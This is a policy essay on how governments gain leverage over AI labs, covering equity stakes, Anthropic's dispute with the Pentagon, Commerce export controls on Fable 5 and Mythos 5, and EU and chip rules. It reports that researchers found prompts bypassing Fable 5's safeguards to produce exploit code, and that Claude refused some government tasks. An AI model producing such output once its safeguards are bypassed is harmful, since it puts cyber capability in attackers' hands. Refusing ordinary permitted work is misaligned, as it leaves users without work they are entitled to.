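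The administration's interest has moved to Nvidia. Officials told Semafor on December 1 that people should take Trump's talk of a stake seriously, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objects that Nvidia doesn't need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that Nvidia has no comparable grants to convert into shares, so it is unclear how a deal would work. A stake would affect nearly every lab, because the government would own part of a company that decides who gets scarce chips first.

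The number of federal deals makes such a stake easier to imagine. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* calls the total unprecedented. But Cato, whose count of 41 deals others have used, says only 15 had closed and four had partly closed. The other 22 had only been announced. A Senate defence bill would give the Pentagon clear authority to buy stakes until 2037, but only in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. It wouldn't settle whether the government may take shares in an AI lab.

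### Too important to let fail

A company can gain power over a government if its failure would do more damage than the government is willing to accept, as banks learned long ago. Altman has said that when something becomes large enough, the federal government is in effect its insurer of last resort, though he later said he meant catastrophes caused by AI, not a lab's debts.

A lab can borrow more cheaply if lenders expect the government to rescue it, even if nobody has promised a rescue. In the example above, suppose lenders believed there was a 50% chance that the government would repay them after a default. They would expect to lose 1.5% a year instead of 3%, and competition would push the interest rate down to about 7%. The lab would save $1.5 billion a year without paying a fee or accepting a condition. It would also have a reason to borrow more and to make more companies depend on its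 survival, because both make a rescue more likely.

Sacks's answer was that America has several labs, so it could do without one. This is persuasive about the technology, because most of OpenAI's customers could move to Claude or Gemini if OpenAI stopped tomorrow, though a chip shortage would slow them down until others could use OpenAI's machines. The argument is weaker for the suppliers and lenders, to whom OpenAI has promised more than $1 trillion. Microsoft could withstand losing such a large customer, but a weaker cloud company that had borrowed to build for OpenAI might not. A government worried about a chain of defaults might then help the creditors even if it did not care about the lab.

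A government rescue of a lab needn't protect its owners. When the US government rescued General Motors in 2009, the factories kept running but the old shareholders lost almost everything. The government later sold its shares at a loss of roughly $10 billion, OPB reports. Officials could treat a lab the same way, keeping its staff employed and its models running under new owners. The threat of collapse would therefore help lenders more than founders, and a founder who used it to get public money would probably lose control of the company.

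Sacks's argument fails in a country with only one serious lab. France could not replace Mistral with a comparable French company, so Mistral has more leverage over its government than its size suggests. Any state-favoured lab has the same advantage if its government has promised voters a national champion. That government may have to keep funding the lab even when it falls behind, and can't easily threaten to stop.

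### Land, power and the obsolescing bargain

A state that never invests in a lab can still gain power over it as a host. The economist Raymond Vernon described how hosts gain power over multinational companies in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a mining company digs, it can choose among countries, so a host offers it low taxes and other generous terms. Once the company has spent its money on a mine it can't move, the host can raise taxes or demand a share, and the company will tolerate a lot before it abandons the site. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain because the original terms lose their force over time.

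A data centre looks like a mine in this respect, because states compete for it with tax breaks and nobody can move the building or its grid connection afterwards. But the racks of chips, which are the most expensive part, could be moved by truck. Lenders put up $34.5 billion for a little over a gigawatt of the TPUs that Anthropic leases, compared with about $10.6 billion a gigawatt for the five data centres described earlier. On those figures, the racks account for around three-quarters of the money.

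Racks removed from a data centre are useful only if another site can house them. If Anthropic had to leave a one-gigawatt site and waited a year for another, it would lose one year of the chips' five-year lease, or about $7 billion of their cost. A host could in theory demand almost that much before leaving became cheaper. In practice, contracts and courts would limit the demand, and making it would deter future investors. The chips' short life also helps the lab. A copper mine may run for fifty years, but a data centre needs new chips after about five, and the operator can choose to install them elsewhere.

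Kobrin (1987) found a similar difference when he tested Vernon's idea on 563 foreign subsidiaries of American manufacturers. Unlike mining companies, manufacturers did not generally lose bargaining power over time. Where technology changed quickly, companies kept their bargaining power because host governments still wanted what they would bring next.

The pause on grid connections in Texas in August 2026 is a useful test of Vernon's theory for AI. A pause puts pressure on projects still waiting to connect, whereas Vernon would expect a host to put the most pressure on sites already running, because their owners have sunk the most money. Developers of the waiting projects may have bought land and ordered chips, and the chips lose value every month without electricity. A lab with a working site in Texas is much safer, and may benefit if the pause delays a competitor. The host's bargaining power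 therefore seems to peak between a developer's first large purchase and the day the electricity comes on.

In 2023, the utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres around Columbus. It later resumed under a tariff that makes large new sites pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many developers had requested power they weren't sure they would use. In Texas, a 2025 state law lets the grid operator cut off large users during emergencies if they connected after that year, but developers know this before they build.

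Labs can protect themselves by spreading their sites. Anthropic uses or has leased capacity in Indiana, Tennessee, New York and Kentucky, among other states, so it would lose only part of its computing in a dispute with one governor. Spreading takes time because labs have to book capacity far ahead, and it helps less if many places turn against data centres at once. Stan reports that TIME asked Trump about a poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building them. He replied that they lower local taxes and cited Loudoun County in Virginia, which he said had made $1.5 billion from them. Dependence on that money gives a county good reason to keep data centre operators happy, but counties without data centres have little to lose by refusing them.

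Spreading sites across America does not protect a lab from the federal government, whose laws apply at all of them. A lab could build abroad, but it would still need American permission to export the most advanced chips, and its host might be a state like Abu Dhabi that also owns some of its shares. The federal government has also begun to act as a landlord. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centres. A lab that builds on one of them will be the tenant of a government that can also restrict its exports and cancel its government contracts.

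## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to cancel its contract with Anthropic and forbid other companies to deal with it. Only a government can do the second. The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size, so the case helps separate the Pentagon's power as a customer from its legal power.

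### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which draws on emails between the two sides.

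The military already had looser terms than ordinary customers. It could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic could enforce these two limits only through the contract, because it could not see how the military used Claude Gov or switch it off.

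In the autumn of 2025, during talks about a new military AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He said Anthropic would help the Pentagon switch if it preferred another supplier.

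On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's capabilities and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president require companies to prioritize defence orders, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the two limits. He did not invoke the act.

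Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving those that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

That addition could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, Hegseth's order made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which relied on them for computing and sales. The cloud companies kept supplying Anthropic, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order.

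### What the two designations bar

Hegseth signed two formal designations on March 3 under separate laws. Both laws let him exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for banning a government contractor. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The defence authorisation act for 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
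| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| What the designation bars | Anthropic's products in the military's national-security systems, whether it sells them directly or through a contractor | Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon |
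| Result in court | Struck down in August | Upheld in September |

Neither designation stops a defence contractor from using Claude in its civilian business. A company that writes software for a fighter aircraft can't use Claude on that project, but can use it on software for an airline. The boundary is less clear for office work, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects it to vary from case to case (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Contractors may also have to identify and report where they or their subcontractors use Claude in government work. Some will probably decide that avoiding Claude altogether is easier than checking.

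### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under section 3252. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims.

Lin's decision depended heavily on the difference between the government acting as a customer and the government using its legal powers. Courts give officials some latitude to end a contract or decline to award one, even if the contractor has criticised them. Lin held that a permanent ban by every agency, combined with a boycott by private companies, went well beyond a customer's choice. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude, but it could not use the law to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly.

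Trump's order is the least clear-cut of the three measures. Each agency can normally choose its own software, but when the president tells all of them to drop one supplier permanently, the result is much like a formal ban on a contractor. Lin found that Anthropic was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before losing its right to compete for federal work. She rejected one argument against the order, that the president lacked constitutional authority to issue it.

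The government's written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the outcome. It listed Anthropic's hostility "through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, which Lin took as direct evidence of retaliation. Michael wrote the memo while he was still negotiating the contract, although the Pentagon's rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence.

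The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But a deployed model doesn't change by itself, Anthropic can't access it, and the military and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a later version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same. In her view, section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a company openly insisting on a contract term.

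### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under section 4713. On April 8 it declined to suspend that designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but thought its interests were mainly financial. They gave more weight to keeping courts out of the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

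The same three judges upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without meaning any harm. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the majority read section 4713 as covering what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever its motive. Training Claude to decline certain tasks therefore counted as manipulation.

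MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority was persuaded by evidence that Claude had refused some tasks from government users, and by a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might fail when needed. He also rejected the retaliation claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

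Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a national-security threat.

There is little evidence that Claude would fail in battle. The refusals described in the California court's record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix them. The majority's concern about future versions is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic decides how to train them and no test can cover every situation. But the military decides whether to install a new version, and it could keep the old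 one while it looked for another supplier.

The two courts could reach different results on the statutes because the statutes are worded differently. Their findings on motive are much harder to reconcile, since Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the government's actions to a failed negotiation.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit on October 13. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert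 Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances. The section 4713 designation stays in force unless the court changes its decision. National Law Review reports that the California court has issued a permanent injunction and that nothing further has happened in that case.

### Should the Pentagon accept a supplier's limits?

The government's first argument is about who should decide how the military fights. Congress sets legal limits on the armed forces, courts can enforce them, and voters can remove the officials in charge, but neither voters nor these institutions chose Anthropic's executives. If several suppliers each added their own rules, a commander with a lawful order would need to know which systems he could use under those rules to carry it out.

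Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said to him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer facing an incoming missile can't wait for a company to approve an exception. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an earlier operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

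The government also argues that cancelling Anthropic's contract would not remove the problem, because other contractors build Claude into what they sell. In a CNBC interview reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that the Pentagon's suppliers include weapons developers, and that Claude is a risk to the supply chain if Anthropic's terms stop them from using it for weapons. This is a good reason to want more than a cancellation. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules appear able to deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael's original memo had not mentioned the problem.

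Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more moderate case. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because the military then can't be certain what its systems will do.

Anthropic agrees that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions. It argues that a developer knows where its model fails, and that a model may be unable to do a lawful task safely. A manufacturer that warns a buyer not to use a machine for a certain job is usually being helpful. The military had also worked under these limits for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and raised no supply-chain concern. If it now found the limits unacceptable, it could buy from another lab.

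The government's arguments justify refusing to buy Claude and give some support for keeping it out of contractors' weapons work. They don't explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude, or why Amazon should have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to companies well outside AI. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff to a war zone without enough protection, or a cloud company if it threatened to cut off service over an unpaid bill. If officials can treat a refused contract term as a security risk, they can use the threat of that label, as well as the money they are offering, to get companies to accept their terms.

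### What the designation cost

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year over two years, or about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue run rate of roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025. By May 2026 the run rate had passed $47 billion, and $100 million was about 0.2% of it. Between those dates, the run rate grew by an average of more than $100 million a day.

Anthropic claimed much larger losses in the California court. It said that, without an injunction, the measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the contract. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the orders. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, had already switched to a rival's model for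 work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

These are Anthropic's estimates, and the company had a reason to make them large. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that the billions Anthropic says it has lost are not damages awarded by a court.

The government's lawyers cited Anthropic's growth as evidence that its reputation had not suffered. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the measures within a month. Growth after that is weak evidence of what the measures would have done if they had stayed in force. It also does not show how much Anthropic would have sold without the dispute, since a company whose run rate grows more than fivefold in five months can lose billions of dollars of business and still report record sales.

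No court ever suspended the narrower designation, though, so the growth is some evidence of how Anthropic fared under it. The company could evidently do without the Pentagon's business, at least while computing was so scarce that other customers were waiting.

### How much the military needed Claude

Amodei could refuse partly because the military was already relying on his product. The Pentagon had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to the D.C. Circuit's April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). These reportedly included the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, according to Adevărul, which cites Al Jazeera. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

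On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that Claude was hard to replace. Anthropic could replace the lost revenue almost at once, so commercially the Pentagon depended on Anthropic more than Anthropic depended on the Pentagon. The government had the upper hand only because it could also use the law.

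The Pentagon also had other labs to turn to. Hegseth told Amodei in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. But switching takes time, because the military has to test the new model and contractors have to rebuild products that rely on the old one. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced terminated contracts and would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. Much of the cost of replacing Claude therefore fell on companies that had no part in the dispute.

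Officials kept talking to Anthropic throughout the dispute. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Amodei and senior White House staff discussed working together on it. News reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. Michael said in May that Mythos was a separate national-security matter because it could find and fix such flaws. The Pentagon could find another general-purpose model fairly easily, but it seems to have been less willing to do without Mythos.

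Lin saw these contacts as a sign that officials did not believe their own warnings. She drew the same conclusion from Hegseth's threat to declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act, days before he called the company a danger. But a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and a refusal does the most harm when the military has no substitute. That doesn't explain, however, why officials would seek more software from a company they suspected of planning to sabotage it. The continued contacts did not persuade the D.C. Circuit, which described the government's work with Anthropic as limited.

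On November 20, the day after Anthropic's listing, Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or for its supply chain, though he did not rule out other uses. If he was right, the military had replaced Claude in its war work within nine months. Anthropic had kept both of its limits.

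## Laws that make government permission necessary

Anthropic could manage without the Pentagon's business but not without the Commerce Department's consent. In June 2026 the department used export law to stop the company from supplying its two newest models to foreigners. Export law applies to a company whether or not it has ever taken public money. Exporting controlled technology without a licence is an offence, and a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for the people responsible, up to 20 years in prison.

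A permission like this is an extreme case under the withdrawal test because the lab has no other supplier. The replacement time is however long officials take to change their minds or a court takes to overrule them.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

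On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere. Foreign persons included organisations incorporated abroad and anyone who was not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered a bank in Paris, a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle and some of Anthropic's own researchers. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

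Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking passports at sign-up would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many requests come from software that customers have connected to Claude, and that foreign staff or contractors may be using that software. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

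On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

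### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

The government feared that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the underlying model's hacking skills. Amazon researchers had found prompts that made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the official account given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that they turned to export law only after Anthropic refused.

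Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. It called the flaws minor and already known. After more testing, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its less capable Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such findings would halt new releases across the industry.

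Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, though it says that government researchers at CAISI also examined the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. The better argument for the order is that a safeguard that fails on a routine task may later fail on a dangerous one, and Anthropic says no model can resist every bypass. But that reasoning applies to any lab with a similar model, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict the others.

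Amazon's role is awkward because it is Anthropic's investor, supplier and rival. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's export-control office, would neither confirm nor deny this to Congress, and said the order rested on the government's own evaluation. The outage also cost Amazon sales of Claude, so there is no particular reason to think it wanted a ban. Still, Amazon supplied the finding behind the order, although it has no vote in Anthropic and no shareholder could have issued such an order.

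Anthropic made concessions before the controls ended. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help with testing and quick reports of serious bypasses. It also promised a "significant compute allocation", even though it was short of chips. Some of these promises extended work already under way, so Anthropic did not make all of them in exchange for getting the models back. But DW reports that Lutnick's letter tied the end of the restrictions to commitments by Anthropic, including one to look for security problems proactively.

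The direct financial damage seems to have been bearable, since Anthropic still made an operating profit that quarter. But eighteen days is roughly a seventh of the four-month lead that closed models have over open ones, so a ban lasting all summer would have been far more serious.

### What an is-informed letter is, and how to fight one

The Commerce Department normally controls exports by publishing rules about listed items. It can also privately send one company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement binds the company immediately, without public notice or comment.

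Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has fairly regularly used letters like the one to Anthropic for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before issuing a public rule. Nvidia received one covering its A100 and H100 chips in August 2022, about six weeks before Commerce issued the general controls. Those earlier letters concerned particular buyers or countries, while the one to Anthropic covered foreigners everywhere.

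A company that receives such a letter can apply for the licence. Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve the letter, but those departments do review licence applications. Commerce could therefore close Anthropic's foreign markets by itself, but the Defense Department, which was then fighting Anthropic in court, would have reviewed an application to reopen them.

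An administrative appeal looks no more promising. Under *Part 756* of the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office, a person directly harmed by one of the bureau's actions can appeal to the under secretary. The action normally stays in force during the appeal. Here the under secretary, Kessler, would have had to overrule a letter that his own superior had signed.

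Courts also offer limited help. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of whether an agency acted arbitrarily. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Similarly, Moloney (2025) writes that decisions about the Entity List, Commerce's blacklist of foreign organisations, often lack transparency and that courts can do little about them.

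Anthropic complied and negotiated, but a customer sued. Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada and had been using Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

A person who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but not the model. In three advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export office did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, and companies have relied on those opinions since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

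Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares chatbot access with ordinary software. Export rules on foreigners inside the country cover source code, which people can read, but not object code, which machines run, even though a skilled engineer can work back from object code to something like the source. Commerce might argue that a foreign lab could use Claude's answers to copy it through distillation. But the chance of laborious copying does not make object code an export, and it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

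Rozenshtein gives Commerce a better argument. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and some of Fable 5's answers might help someone build a controlled hacking tool. Each such answer could then itself be an export. But the letter named the models, not dangerous answers, and did not identify any controlled items they would help to make.

The letter's two legal grounds also have problems. One covers goods that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, so it is a questionable basis for cutting off Canada. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from the office of Rep. Liccardo, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had carried out the consultation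 and public notice the statute requires for such technologies. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one.

Rozenshtein calls the government's authority at least plausible on its face, and more so than for the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designations. The Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. Commerce appears to have a strong legal case for controlling the model's weights and a weak one for controlling ordinary use of a chatbot. Control over weights still matters, because a lab that moved abroad to escape American law would have to take its weights with it.

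### Voluntary reviews with a threat behind them

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of new models. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order directed several agencies, including the National Security Agency, to devise classified tests of hacking ability within 60 days and to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". A developer can then give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

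Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order expressly creates no licence or permit. But when a congressman asked in July what would make the next lab come forward, Kessler said companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already described the scheme as voluntary in form with mandatory implications.

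In the earlier example of a model that earns $500 million a month, waiting 30 days for a review costs the lab about $500 million. If refusing risked a ban that wiped out an eight-month lead worth $4 billion, the lab should accept the review whenever it thought refusal raised the chance of that ban by more than 12.5 percentage points. If it expected only another eighteen-day ban, which would cost about $300 million, it would do better to refuse. So the threat works only if labs believe the next ban could last much longer than the first.

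On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the administration's request, which it had reason to take seriously. OpenAI called this a short-term step toward wider release within weeks, though Axios reports that it also described the government's reviews as unsustainable. The administration apparently gained a say over OpenAI's first customers without a formal order.

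The White House accord of September 29 is weaker still. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, who agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure. The accord does not require companies to get anyone's consent before releasing a model, though an auditor's findings could give officials grounds for an order under another law.

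Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacks a trusted way to evaluate models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. Anthropic does not object to needing government permission as such. Days before the letter, Dario Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. Such a law would make every lab ask for permission, but it would also limit what an official could demand in return.

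### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. All makers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

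The European Commission can demand information, test a model itself and require a lab to fix what it finds. If necessary, it can restrict a model in the EU or order the lab to withdraw it. It can also fine a lab up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. For Anthropic, the maximum fine based on 2025 revenue is about $138 million. A fine in 2027 could exceed $1 billion, because the company's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone.

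| | American is-informed letter | European order to withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A security risk that officials identify, with no published test for models | Breach of published duties, or a serious and substantiated systemic risk |
| Before the order | No hearing required | The lab can respond, and the Commission may first open a formal dialogue |
| Reach | Foreign persons everywhere | The EU market |
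| Review | Internal appeal and narrow claims in court | The EU's courts |

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10 trillion trillion operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 is above this threshold and that Kimi K2.5, a far more capable model, is below it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it would have to justify doing so. As training becomes more efficient, a rule based on compute will miss more of the models it was meant to cover.

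The Commission is not publicly known to have fined a lab or ordered a model off the market with these powers. It has relied mainly on a voluntary code of practice that shows labs how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A few months is too short to judge whether the Commission will use its strongest powers, particularly against American companies whose government might retaliate. For now, European law requires staff time and paperwork from the labs, but they could still lose access to the European market.

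### Chip controls as a tax on Chinese labs

American chip controls raise the price of the computing Chinese labs need and limit how much they can get, but the labs don't need Washington's permission to train or release a model.

US export controls introduced in October 2022 barred the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links between chips, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. The US government barred the H800 a year later. Its successor, the H20, calculates far more slowly but has fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. In April 2025 the government required a licence for that chip too, then relented in the summer. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered applications for the more powerful H200 case by case.

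The invented figures below show how such rules would affect a lab with $300 million to spend. One unit of computing is the amount of work one unrestricted chip does.

| Source of chips | Price per chip | Work per chip | Computing for $300 million | Cost of 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | $30,000 | 1 unit | 10,000 units | $300 million |
| Weaker, permitted | $15,000 | 0.4 units | 8,000 units | $375 million |
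| Domestic | $20,000 | 0.5 units | 7,500 units | $400 million |
| Smuggled | $45,000 | 1 unit | 6,667 units | $450 million |

In this example the controls act like a tax of 25% to 50%. A lab with rich backers can pay it, but weaker chips also need more space and electricity, and domestic ones need new software. The comparison doesn't hold when there aren't enough chips at any price. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

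Chinese labs have found several ways round the shortage. DeepSeek's engineers rewrote low-level software to make better use of the H800's slow links. Other labs distil American models or rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Renting works because using a distant computer has not normally counted as an export. The same legal gap caused problems for the June directive, and the Remote Access Security Act would close it. If Commerce were right that it can already control remote access, it could restrict these rentals without waiting for Congress.

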